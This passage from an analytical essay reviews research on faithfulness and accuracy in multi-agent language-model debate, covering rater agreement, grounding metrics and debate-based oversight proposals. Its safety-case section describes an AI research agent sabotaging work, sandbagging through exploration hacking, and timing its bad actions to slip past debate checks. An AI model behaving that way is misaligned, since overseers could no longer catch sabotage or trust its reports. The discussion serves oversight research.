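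The shifts are large, but the language, subject matter and items all changed together. A rater might be stricter in a second language, more lenient about biomedical claims that are hard to check, or responding to better or worse reasoning. The two raters moved in opposite directions, so item quality can't be the whole explanation, since it should have moved both the same way.

H and L had also given the lowest and highest average scores of the ten Korean raters, and both moved towards the middle. People with extreme results in one set of measurements tend to have less extreme results in the next, even if the task hasn't changed. The gap between their averages shrank from 2.71 points to 0.51, so an equally good description is that the two raters disagreed strongly in Korean and much less in English. To isolate the effect of language, the same people would have to rate the same items in both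 languages, and rate some items twice in one language to show how much their scores vary anyway.

Some of Shin's claims about this study can't be right. The preprint states that the Korean and English groups diverged "on the same items", but one group rated FEVER and the other SciFact. It also reports a near-zero kappa between the eight Korean-only raters and the one English-only rater, but they had no items in common, so kappa couldn't be calculated.

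Shin reasonably limits the conclusion to common rating practices, in which people without specialist training use short scales, and leaves open whether trained experts or more detailed instructions would produce better agreement. The study gives good reason to distrust an average faithfulness score from a few untrained raters, but it is weak evidence that people can't judge grounding.

### The missing check on SFS

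Before the experiment, Shin predicted a correlation above 0.70 between SFS and the human ratings, but declined to calculate it after seeing how little the raters agreed. Unreliable ratings weaken any correlation, so a low figure wouldn't have shown that SFS was wrong. Still, Shin could have reported the figure with that caveat. Shin could also have made a better comparison, using the English raters' judgments of whether a response contained an unsupported claim. Those raters agreed moderately well on this question, and SFS is supposed to detect such claims.

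SFS therefore has no human validation. Shin argues instead that it is more stable than human judgement, because it ranks the procedures in the same order whichever model splits the responses into claims. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that SFS measures faithfulness, since a word count would also give the same ranking whoever did the counting.

Shin reports that the SocraSynth debate scored lower than the single answer on SFS but higher on FActScore (0.59 versus 0.32), an older metric that checks a response's claims against Wikipedia instead of the supplied evidence. Shin attributes the difference to debaters making many true claims that the supplied evidence doesn't support, as agent B did about the regulators. This may well be correct, but SFS may also miss real support, for example when a claim combines two passages. Human readers could settle this by checking the passages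 for support for each claim that FActScore accepts and SFS rejects.

### Narrower questions

Wan and colleagues had three annotators check the materials for their experiment on lost facts, and these annotators agreed far more than Shin's.

| What the annotators judged | Match with the intended label | Agreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts are critical to the issue | 0.767 | 0.541 |
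| Whether a post is faithful to the evidence its agent received | 0.900 | 0.789 |
| Whether a post takes its assigned side | 0.980 | 0.947 |

Agreement fell as the question called for more judgement. A rater can tell whether a post answers yes or no just by reading it, but deciding whether a fact is critical requires imagining how leaving it out would change someone's view of the issue.

The middle row is the closest to grounding, and 0.789 suggests that people can agree about grounding when they have a definite set of facts to compare with the text. But the task was easier than Shin's, because the agents were told to mention all their facts and nearly always did, which left few difficult cases. The two studies may also measure agreement differently, so the order of Wan's three figures is more informative than how far they are from Shin's 0.018.

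Together with the yes-or-no results from Shin's English raters, this suggests that much of the disagreement comes from asking for one overall score. A response might make three supported claims, one unsupported claim and a weak inference. Two raters who agree about every sentence might still score it differently, one giving it a 4 because most of it is fine and the other a 2 because the unsupported claim is the main reason for the verdict.

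None of these questions is about causal faithfulness. Wan's annotators could see whether a post contained an agent's facts, but not whether those facts had influenced the agent's position. Jacovi and Goldberg object that people judge how plausible an explanation is rather than how faithful it is, and this would still apply if raters agreed perfectly.

### Models as raters on Shin's items

Shin also gave 15 of the items to six language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B, and asked them to audit the reasoning. On average the models identified six of the 15 as unfaithful. Llama-3-70B did best with nine, and the human raters identified none. Shin suggests that automated auditors could complement unreliable human ones.

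The comparison can't support this, because nobody had established that the 15 items were unfaithful. Shin chose items where Theorem 1, the bound on closed debates, "predicts unfaithfulness". But the theorem doesn't constrain any single debate, so it can't show that an individual response is unfaithful, and a model that disagreed with the label may have been right.

Shin also describes no faithful items for comparison, so the test didn't measure whether auditors could tell unfaithful reasoning from faithful reasoning. A program that called everything unfaithful would have scored 15 out of 15, so a higher score may only reflect a greater tendency to call reasoning unfaithful.

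The human score of zero is puzzling too. H reported an unsupported claim in every Korean item, and each English rater did so in about half of the items or more, so some people had evidently noticed problems whichever group the 15 items came from. The zero probably reflects how Shin combined the raters' scores, since averaging one very strict rater's scores with those of several lenient raters can easily give a result on the favourable side of a cut-off. The preprint doesn't explain the rule for combining them. It calls the models' result a sixfold improvement over people, which can't be calculated from a human score of zero.

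Even if the labels were right, 15 items are too few for a precise estimate. Llama's score of nine out of 15 has a 95% interval of about 32% to 84%. The models are also several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Using a debater's own confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each word piece as it writes. Keramati and colleagues tested whether these probabilities reveal weak reasoning in a debate. One agent, the Constructor, builds a case, and another, the Auditor, looks for flaws in it. A third agent reads both sides and gives the final answer. A separate model then rates the Constructor's and Auditor's reasoning and flags critical failures, such as when an agent invents evidence, seriously contradicts itself or breaks the rules of its role.

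Keramati and colleagues planned to study three kinds of task: scoring student essays against a rubric, solving mathematics problems and answering factual questions. They report results only for the essays, and the abstract they published in July 2026 still describes the study across all three domains as a proposal. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5-mini judged their reasoning. The researchers also planned to relate both confidence and judged quality to the accuracy of the final answer, but they report no such results. The study therefore can't yet show whether debates that reach the right answer contain better reasoning.

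On the essays, both agents' confidence started high, fell sharply over about the first 50 word pieces, levelled off, and became erratic near the end of the response. The Constructor stayed slightly more confident than the Auditor through the middle. Confidence also predicted the judge's ratings of reasoning better for the Constructor than for the Auditor.

| What the judge rated | Correlation with confidence, Constructor | Correlation with confidence, Auditor |
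|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.384 | 0.170 |
| Quality of justification | 0.319 | 0.231 |
| Grounding in the evidence | 0.289 | 0.103 |

For both agents, confidence correlated least with grounding, the quality that matters most in a debate over supplied evidence. A model can evidently write fluently and confidently about things that are not in the text it received.

For critical failures, Keramati and colleagues report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed response has lower confidence than a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, two failed responses and three sound ones can be paired in six ways. If the failed response has the lower confidence in five of those pairs, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

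The practical value of an AUROC of 0.804 depends on how common failures are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses contain a critical failure, the confidence scores follow bell curves of equal width, and we set the cut-off so that the error rate is the same for failed and sound responses. For the Constructor, a check based on these scores would catch about 73 of the failures but also flag about 245 sound responses, so only 23% of its warnings would be correct. For the Auditor, it would catch about 60 failures and wrongly flag about 365 sound responses, so 14% of its warnings would be correct. Such a check could help decide which responses to read first, but it couldn't replace reading them.

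The real figures may be lower. Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising confidence, such as its average over the opening or its variation near the end, then averaged the strongest result for each set of essays. Picking the best of many measures tends to exaggerate how well any one of them would work on new essays.

They suggest that the difference between the agents arises because supporting an argument follows a more predictable path than criticising one. The instructions may also contribute, since the Auditor must use evidence that the Constructor hasn't cited, which could make even its good arguments less predictable. The correlations would also be lower if the judge gave most of the Auditor's responses similar ratings.

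All these predictions are about another model's opinion. GPT-5-mini may be wrong when it flags invented evidence, and the paper reports no human check. Keramati and colleagues planned to compare several judges and to run the same judge repeatedly, but report no results for either. They also acknowledge that confidence and judged quality may both reflect an explanation written after the fact rather than the process that produced the answer.

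### Finding the faulty step

A judge may detect that reasoning is flawed without being able to locate the flaw. *C2-Faith*, a 2026 benchmark by Mittal and Arike, tests how well language models judge the reasoning of single models. Shin summarises its main result as a gap of 26 to 33 percentage points between detecting a flaw and locating it.

In a debate, it matters a good deal where an error occurs in an agent's reasoning. If an agent bases its verdict on how long the patients in a trial stayed, misstating the number of patients hardly affects the argument, but misstating the length of their stay invalidates it. A judge that reports only "unfaithful" doesn't distinguish the two cases, nor does it identify which claim to delete for a procedure that repairs reasoning by removing unsupported claims.

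Raw percentages can exaggerate the gap between detecting a flaw and locating it because, like raw agreement between raters, they don't correct for chance. If half of all responses contain a flaw, a judge that guesses will be right about its presence 50% of the time, but if it has to guess which of ten steps is faulty, it will be right only 10% of the time. If a judge detects flaws with 80% accuracy and locates them with 50% accuracy, the raw gap is 30 points. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, changes the two figures to 0.60 and 0.44, so about half of the gap came from the lower chance of guessing the right step.

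Debate also makes reasoning harder to rate because an error in one message may reappear in several others. Three agents writing over three rounds produce nine messages, and the judge has to find the one where the error started and work out whether the agents who repeated it relied on it or only copied it.

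## What debate-based oversight assumes about reasoning

Researchers proposed judged debate to train models on questions that people cannot answer or check without help, by rewarding whichever model the judge prefers. Shin objects that such proposals assume that "accuracy convergence entails faithfulness convergence", meaning that debaters who reach correct answers must also be reasoning faithfully. If they do assume this, the gap between accuracy and faithfulness would undermine a leading plan for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

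The original debate proposals mostly don't assume that a debater's argument is its real reason for its answer. They need the judge to reward correct answers, which requires arguments that hold up under attack, and an argument can do that without being the debater's real reason.

### The original debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through a zero-sum game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true and training finds the best strategies, both agents should end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

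One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The rules make her divide her total between the two halves of the range, so she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows the second figure is wrong and challenges it. Alice divides it again, into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second figure again, and two more challenges leave Alice claiming that 15 is prime. The judge can see that it isn't, so Bob wins.

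The judge only had to add small numbers and check whether 15 is prime. Each challenge halves the range, so a debate about the primes below a billion would need about 30 challenges.

If Alice had claimed six, she would have had a correct reply to every challenge. She might have counted the primes, or remembered the total and worked out the smaller figures only when the rules required them. In the second case, her argument wouldn't have produced her answer, but it would still have been valid and she would have won.

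Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version of debate in which the judge is a program with limited running time. With perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. When one model answers without an opponent, the same judge can settle only questions in NP, where a correct solution is quick to check. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because real models do not play perfectly and human judges are not programs.

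In this proposal, honesty is a property of what the agents tell the judge. After training, users can take the agent's opening answer without running the debate, so they may get a correct answer with no reasons. The proposal also doesn't treat agreement between the agents as evidence. Even when they give the same answer, the judge still has to choose between them based on what they say.

One optional refinement comes closer to causal faithfulness by letting each agent read the other's activations (the internal numbers a network computes while producing its output) from earlier turns. Irving and colleagues expect this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute in front of the judge. They suggest it because it could make good play easier to learn, but their theoretical argument doesn't depend on it.

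### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

The PSPACE result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras drop this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They define a debate in which the side arguing for the correct answer can expect a higher pay-off than its opponent, even with a fixed limit on its own computing time. In training, these pay-offs create an incentive for correct answers. The guarantee covers only the pay-offs, so it would still hold if the side arguing for the correct answer had built its argument after settling on that answer.

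Obfuscated arguments are a harder problem for limited debaters. They contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable amount of time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how this happens when Alice breaks a problem into parts, answers each part, and lets Bob challenge one. If exactly one of her answers is wrong and Bob can't work out which, he has to guess.

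Its example is testing whether a number is prime. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime and supports this with three smaller claims: that it has no divisor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. The last claim is false, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone can find the error in a number this small. A computer can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, but no known method for ordinary computers finds its divisors in a reasonable time. Bob may therefore know that Alice is wrong without being able to show where. If she offers 100 ranges, he has a 1% chance of picking the one that contains a divisor, and he has to guess again when she divides that range.

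A judge in this position cannot tell whether the argument is valid, even if Alice is candid. She may have reached her answer by exactly the steps she states, which would make her reasoning causally faithful, and still be unable to find the error herself.

Prover-estimator debate is designed to make such arguments lose. Bob gives each claim a probability instead of choosing one to attack. For example, if Alice's conclusion needs all 100 of her claims to be true and Bob can't tell them apart, he might give each a probability of 99%. If the claims were independent, the probability that all of them were true would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so Bob would have shown that her argument is weak without finding the flaw.

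The same calculation shows why the method needs arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't change the conclusion. A sound argument with 100 essential steps would look just as weak to Bob if he were only 99% sure of each one. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note that the method gives no answer to unstable questions. That is safe but unhelpful, and it could rule out many of the questions people most want answered. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores a different solution, using protocols with one prover and no opponent.

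Shin's charge also covers *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 paper by Lang and colleagues. Weak-to-strong generalisation means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. A correct label is useful for this regardless of which argument helped the weaker model choose it, so faithfulness would matter only if the strong model also learned from the arguments.

### The steps of the debate safety case

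A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. (Shin's reference list gives their paper a different title and its first author the wrong first name.) The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The sketch makes four main claims:

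- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Further training during use keeps that fraction small.
- In this setting, so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as "outputting correct answers", so they do not need to infer honest reasoning from correct answers in their sketch.

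The second claim contains most of the theory. People can't check the agent's answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with an imaginary process, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge assess every path. If each of ten turns allowed three replies, M would have to assess 59,049 paths, while a debate follows only one. Buhl and colleagues argue that strong debaters would choose a path leading to nearly the same answer as M's, and that M's answers would mostly be true.

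Buhl and colleagues point out several ways in which this could fail. Some knowledge comes from experience with many examples, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, and may be hard to defend by deduction. Turning it into deductive arguments might take enormous trees of claims. This worry arises only if a debater can reach an answer in one way and defend it in another, so the sketch already allows for arguments that did not produce the answer. Buhl and colleagues are concerned about how long those arguments would be.

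Another danger is an argument that changes the meaning of a word partway through. In the invented veradine trial, a debater might count rehabilitation as part of a hospital stay in one claim but not in another. A judge who sees only one of the claims could find nothing wrong with it. The argument is invalid, and prover-estimator debate doesn't currently prevent this kind of error.

The agent's motives matter more for the first claim. A model might avoid certain winning arguments so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. A developer could use the model's written reasoning to rule this out only if that reasoning were causally faithful. Buhl and colleagues suggest other evidence. For example, the developer could train Bob further while leaving Alice unchanged. If Alice's reward hardly fell, she was probably not holding back. They acknowledge that nobody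 yet has a reliable method, and call this a major gap in the sketch.

The fourth claim assumes that every error does as much harm as possible, so it doesn't rely on the agent having good motives. But it does depend on when errors happen. Suppose that sabotage takes ten bad actions in one run, that each run has 200 actions, and that 1% of the agent's actions are bad on average. If errors were independent, ten or more would occur in about one run in 25,000. An agent that chose when to err could behave perfectly in four runs and take ten bad actions in the fifth, which would keep its average at 1% but sabotage a fifth of its runs. Training the agent during use might interrupt this pattern, provided that the debates caught the bad actions.

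The finished research paper also has to pass several debates about whether it is true. A false paper with a 20% chance of passing each debate would pass five independent ones about once in 3,000 attempts. But if the judges and debaters shared an error that made them miss the same flaw in all five debates, the extra debates would add no protection.

Buhl and colleagues come closest to the inference Shin attacks when they discuss high-stakes uses, where even one error could be disastrous. They suggest that a proven low error rate should lead people to put "significant weight on something like full intent alignment", meaning that the model is trying to do what its developers want. They are inferring the model's intentions from its answers, but a model could also answer correctly because it expects someone to check, and behave differently when it doesn't. Buhl and colleagues say they are far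 from confident in these ideas and list the link between honesty and alignment as an open problem.

They also conclude that the sketch isn't a strong argument with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for tending to justify a system after it has been developed. Engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism would apply even if every debater reasoned faithfully.

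The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What has to be correct or honest | Main conditions | Need for causal faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | The agents' answers and statements | Lies are harder to defend than to refute; people judge well; training finds strong play | None |
| *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* | The answer | The side with the correct answer can win within its computing limit | None |
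| *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | The answer, by way of the probabilities given to smaller claims | Conclusions are stable | None |
| Buhl and colleagues | The answer, in all but a small fraction of cases | The four claims above | None in the main argument, but motives matter in high-stakes uses |

### Whether the bound on closed debates applies

Judged debate usually meets only one of the four conditions for Shin's theorem, shared parameters, and the proof doesn't need that one. It fails the conditions the proof does need because debaters can still see the question, its evidence and all earlier statements when they write each new one. In the original game, they can also show the judge new pieces of a long document during the debate. The judge then reads the whole exchange and weighs what each side said, whereas a consensus debate might only count votes.

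Debaters with opposed incentives also have less reason to drop inconvenient facts. In a consensus debate, three agents who already agree may all stop mentioning that patients on veradine stayed in hospital two days longer. In a judged debate, the debater arguing for "refuted" gains by mentioning it. This protection is weaker when both debaters are copies of one model and have overlooked the same fact.

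A form of the bound still applies to a judge who can't see the evidence. If the judge learns about the passage only from the transcript, the verdict can't carry more information about the passage than the transcript does. This limit is often harmless. In the first version of the veradine example, identifying the passage took three bits, but settling the claim took only one. The debaters can leave out the other two bits without misleading the judge, as long as they keep the one that settles the claim.

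The limit becomes serious if the judge loses parts of the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. If a program also replaced each group of three with a summary and passed on nothing else, a fact missing from one summary could not return in the next. Judges who only check whether each small step follows from the last need much less of the record, which is why the prime-counting debate works, but they depend on the debaters to bring the dispute to the right step.

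### What trials with a judge have measured

In the first trial, which involved no verbal reasoning, Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits that two debaters could see and the judge could not. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The debaters chose pixels with a search program that could query the judge, so the results show roughly what very strong debaters could achieve.

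| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages are how often the judge reached the right digit. Making the liar commit to one digit accounts for more than two thirds of the gain with four pixels and about half with six. Commitment helps because the liar can't switch to a different lie when a pixel rules out the first. Each debater could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if debaters can't falsify what they reveal. For example, they say a debate over whether a coin landed heads or tails would be useless if nobody uncovers the coin.

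Later trials used language, and most of them used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. Buhl and colleagues summarise these trials as showing that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that models tend to be more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer. Buhl and colleagues also report that the benefit has not carried over to debates where the judge has all or nearly all of the debaters' information. They cite, among other studies, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, a 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* describes the same study more favourably, as evidence that a weak judge can supervise stronger models. Both descriptions could be fair if debate helped in some of the study's settings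 and not in others.

These results concern the judge's verdicts, not the quality of the arguments. The same is true of persuasiveness if researchers define it as how often the judge sides with a debater.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* also examined the arguments. Its debaters had to decide whether a language model's response contained a mistake, for example whether a mathematics problem met all its requirements. The experiment used six pairs of different models to compare competitive debate before a judge with consensus debate and a collaborative version. In the collaborative version, debaters had to supply missing evidence, quote sources exactly, look for weaknesses in their own claims and accept good points from the other side.

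The researchers scored each method with F2, which combines precision (the share of reported mistakes that are real) with recall (the share of real mistakes that the method finds) and gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

If precision and recall are both 0.8, the score is 0.8. Halving recall lowers it to 0.44, while halving precision lowers it only to 0.67. Competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone on four of the six pairs. In the three pairs the paper examines in detail, this was mainly because recall fell sharply, meaning the judge missed more mistakes. Consensus debate was also slightly worse than the stronger model on average, and only collaborative debate was better.

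Fabricated evidence and overconfident claims may explain the poor results of competitive debate. They were the main failings the researchers found there when they coded the debaters' behaviour in the transcripts. In one example, a debater misled the judge by calling a problem "fundamentally flawed". Consensus debaters more often repeated one another's arguments almost word for word. The collaborative version reduced all three failings. Fabricated evidence is a failure of grounding, so this trial measured part of what accuracy doesn't measure.

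The experiment is weaker evidence about debate as a method of oversight. In the three detailed comparisons, the judge was the same model as one of the debaters, not a weaker supervisor. The debaters also had to defend assigned answers, whereas in Irving's proposal they choose their own and nobody has to lie. And they were only following prompts, while Irving hopes that long training in the game will make models honest. The experiment shows that telling models to win can make a judge worse, but it doesn't show what training under a good judge would do.

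The paper also explains this mathematically. Debaters face no greater penalty for making a false argument than a true one, so opposing debaters may settle into arguments that give the judge no useful information. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. A perfect judge would then ignore the debate and do exactly as well as without it. The proof therefore shows that competition alone doesn't guarantee better judgments.

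But it assumes that both sides can say the same things whatever the truth is, which is false if the judge can check some of the evidence. In the digit game, a debater can't reveal a white pixel where the picture is black. In the veradine case, nobody can produce a genuine quotation showing that patients on the drug left sooner. The more the judge can verify, the harder it is to defend a false argument, as Irving's claim about lying requires.

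The paper then ranks collaborative debate first, consensus debate second and competitive debate last, partly because it assumes the worst stable outcome for competitive debate and the best for the other two. The paper also defines collaborative debaters as those whose goal is to inform the judge. A supervisor who could count on that would have much less need for debate. With an untrusted model, a prompt asking for collaboration may not be enough. Exact quotation would still help, but a debater could quote "nine days" correctly and attach it to the wrong group of patients.

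### Checking an argument on its merits

Defenders of judged debate can reply to Shin that a judge can assess an argument regardless of what produced it. A barrister argues for the side that hired her, so her argument isn't the reason she took that side, but the court can still examine her evidence and logic. In debates with assigned answers, the experimenter chooses the debater's position before the debate starts, so the debater's argument can't be what led it to that position. Judges in some of these trials still became more accurate.

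Agent B, for example, answers "refuted" because it remembers that regulators withdrew veradine. In a judged debate, its opponent might point out that the passage doesn't mention regulators, and B might then quote the two lengths of stay instead. That argument is grounded in the passage and valid, so the judge would be right to accept it. Competition would have improved B's stated reasons, but B's answer would still have come from memory rather than from those reasons.

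This reply is convincing when the judge can check the argument and only needs to know whether this answer is correct. It doesn't help when the judge can't follow the argument or find its flaw. The judge then can't safely rely on the debater's apparent sincerity, because a sincere debater can be wrong and a model can learn to seem sincere.

It also doesn't cover what the agent will do in other cases. If the next passage reported shorter stays on veradine, B would still open with "refuted". An opponent could expose the mistake in a debate, but Irving's proposal lets users take the opening answer without a debate. Those users would depend on whatever process produced the answer, and they couldn't reliably infer that process from the good argument B gave last time.

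Some questions are about the model itself, such as why a research agent discarded a set of results. The agent may say that the measurements were faulty, and a debate can establish whether they were. But if the agent would have discarded the results anyway because they counted against the conclusion it wanted, its explanation is false even though the fault was real. To be correct, an answer to this kind of question must be causally faithful, so the judge would need evidence about what the agent would have done if the measurements had been sound.

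## How to report faithfulness alongside accuracy

Suppose an evaluator scores 100 answers from a debate system and reports that 80 are right and 60 have grounded reasons. The number that are both right and grounded could be anything from 40 to 60, because anywhere from none to all of the 20 wrong answers could have grounded reasons.

| | Least overlap | No association | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
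| Right and grounded | 40 | 48 | 60 |
| Right, not grounded | 40 | 32 | 20 |
| Wrong, grounded | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong, not grounded | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Grounded share of right answers | 50% | 60% | 75% |

Two systems can both report 80% accuracy and 60% grounded reasons but differ in how often right answers have grounded reasons. If right answers and grounded reasons overlap as little as possible, every wrong answer has a grounded reason but only 50% of the right ones do, which is below the overall rate of 60%. If they overlap as much as possible, 75% of right answers have grounded reasons. The weak form of the inference, that a right answer makes a grounded reason more likely, is therefore true only in the second case.

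Graded scores have the same problem. Shin's averages for single-agent answers are consistent with any SFS from 0 to 0.59 among the correct answers, depending on how much of the support belonged to wrong ones. For the SocraSynth debate, the range is 0 to 0.44. These ranges overlap, so the published averages don't show that correct answers had less support in the debate than from a single agent.

Evaluators can remove this uncertainty by publishing all four counts or, for a graded score, separate averages for right and wrong answers. If they publish one table per round, readers can see whether a gain in accuracy came with more grounded answers or only more right ones. Evaluators should also report unanimous debates in a separate table.

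The counts mean little unless the evaluator defines them. Bao and colleagues report accuracy both for individual agents and for the group's vote. On questions that invite common misconceptions, ordinary debate scored 77.9% for individual agents and 76.5% for the vote. If four agents split two against two, there is no strict majority, so the debate can score 50% on individual accuracy and still count as wrong on the vote. An evaluator also has to decide how much support makes a response "grounded", preferably before seeing the scores.

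### How the choice of metric can reverse a ranking

Shin's SocraSynth debate scored 0.59 on FActScore, which measures factual accuracy, compared with 0.32 for the single answer, but its SFS score was 39% lower than the single answer's.

Two invented responses show how this can happen.

| | Debater's response | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by the passage | 3 | 2 |
| True claims from elsewhere | 5 | 0 |
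| False claims | 2 | 2 |
| Share of claims that are true | 80% | 50% |
| Share that the passage supports | 30% | 50% |

The debater does better on factual accuracy and worse on grounding because half of its claims are true but come from outside the source. It also makes more supported claims in total, so counting them would favour it too.

Shin reports a correlation of 0.61 between the two metrics, which is compatible with the reversal. Within each procedure, responses with more supported claims may also have more true ones, while debaters as a group add many true claims from outside the passages. (Shin describes FActScore as ranking debate above EGSR, the evidence-checking procedure, but the 0.32 given for comparison is the single answer's score.)

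Part of the gap may instead come from the source used to check claims. FActScore normally uses Wikipedia, which omits many specialised biomedical findings. If Shin also used Wikipedia, a single answer that closely followed a research abstract could lose marks for details missing from Wikipedia, while a debater's general background remarks would pass.

FActScore can't detect a reason like agent B's, which is true but absent from the passage. SFS treats a true outside claim the same as an invented one, and it misses support that is spread over two passages. Neither metric tests whether the response left out an important fact, whether its steps support its conclusion, or whether its reasons produced the answer. Reporting both is still useful, because high factual accuracy with low grounding suggests the model relies on outside knowledge, while low scores on both suggest it is making things up.

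### What else a report needs

Shin recommends that debate researchers report faithfulness alongside accuracy, state which of the four conditions for a closed debate their procedure meets, and interpret any claims about faithfulness with that in mind.

The first recommendation is sound but incomplete, because the four counts can't be recovered from two averages. The second relies on a declaration that is too easy to get wrong, as Shin's own classification of multi-agent debate shows. Publishing one complete prompt from each round, including any earlier conversation still in the model's context, would be more useful. Readers could then check whether the agents could see the evidence.

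Measurement is still necessary even when the declaration is accurate. Shin writes that the theorems are enough to classify any procedure "before empirical testing", but the classification only establishes whether information about the evidence can increase, not what the agents do with it.

In an appendix to the preprint, Shin makes the more practical suggestion of reporting average SFS together with the number of claims, the share of the evidence cited and diagnostics for unsupported claims. Suppose a response makes two claims with support of 0.85 and 0.75, for an average of 0.80. If the agent adds a third claim that the passage also supports, but with a score of 0.50, the average falls to 0.70, even though the response now contains more supported information and no errors. Shin's main table lists accuracy, SFS, confidence and cost, but none of these three additions.

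A report should also state which meaning of faithfulness it measures, and the benchmark limits the choice. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses only accuracy on its three benchmarks: 448 graduate-level science questions, 190 mathematics problems with pictures and 437 questions about real-world scenes. They were chosen because their answers are verifiable. The science questions come without passages, so an evaluator could check whether an agent's steps are valid but couldn't calculate SFS. For the other two benchmarks, SFS would have to compare claims with pictures.

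Evaluators should score the transcript and the final output separately, because the final replies may omit a crucial fact that an early message mentioned. The transcript's score matters to an auditor who can read the whole record, and the final output's score matters to a user who sees only the answer and its explanation.

An evaluator needs at least two controls to attribute any change to debate. The first is a single agent with an ordinary prompt, because the instruction to debate may lower grounding, as Shin's first-round scores suggest. The second is a group whose members revise their answers alone, as in the experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna. Scoring both the reasons and the answers in these conditions would show whether peers changed the grounding.

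Reports should also state how many questions or debates were excluded and why. Bertalanič and Fortuna started with 1,200 questions and kept the 1,017 whose correct answers were valid whole numbers. Removing failed debates after the experiment is more worrying than removing questions beforehand, because debates may fail more often on difficult questions or with long responses.

If people or models rate the reasons, the report should give the raters' agreement beyond chance as well as their average score. It should also state how often an automatic metric matches the human labels. Any claim that the reasons produced the answers should be tested with an intervention, such as keeping the peers' verdicts while replacing their arguments, because even a high grounding score can't support that claim.

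### Measuring the discussion when no answer is known

Questions about policy or ethics often have no agreed answer, so an evaluator can't divide the responses into right and wrong. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose measuring how the agents influence one another. In each round, every agent places itself on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and explains why. A language model rates each explanation from 0 to 1, taking the earlier discussion into account. Four measures use these positions and ratings:

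- Engagement is the average change in position from one round to the next, multiplied by the rating of the explanation. An agent that moves from 2 to 0 with an explanation rated 0.8 contributes 1.6.
- Responsiveness is how often agents move closer to the average of the others' previous positions, with more weight for better explanations.
- Influence asymmetry measures whether the agents mostly move towards one member of the group. It is 0 if all have equal influence and 1 if one has all of it. If three agents have 80%, 10% and 10% of the influence, it is 0.42.
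- Balance is high if disagreement narrows gradually, and low if it disappears in one round or repeatedly shrinks and grows.

For multiple-choice questions, the measures count switches between answers instead of distances.

In tests with GPT-4o, Pitre and colleagues told agents to misbehave in specific ways. When agents refused to change position, the engagement score fell by 81%. When one agent dominated, the score for evenly shared influence fell by 83%. This shows that the formulas respond to the intended behaviour, but it is a weak test, because a measure of changes in position has to fall when agents stop changing position.

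They also asked people which of two debates had the better deliberation, using 60 pairs on city planning and 60 on politics. The average of the four measures matched the majority's choice 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 56% to 63% for a language model's overall judgement and 51% to 57% for whether the agents reached consensus. But they told the annotators to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are largely what the measures were designed to capture. A comparison with people who had not seen that list would be more convincing.

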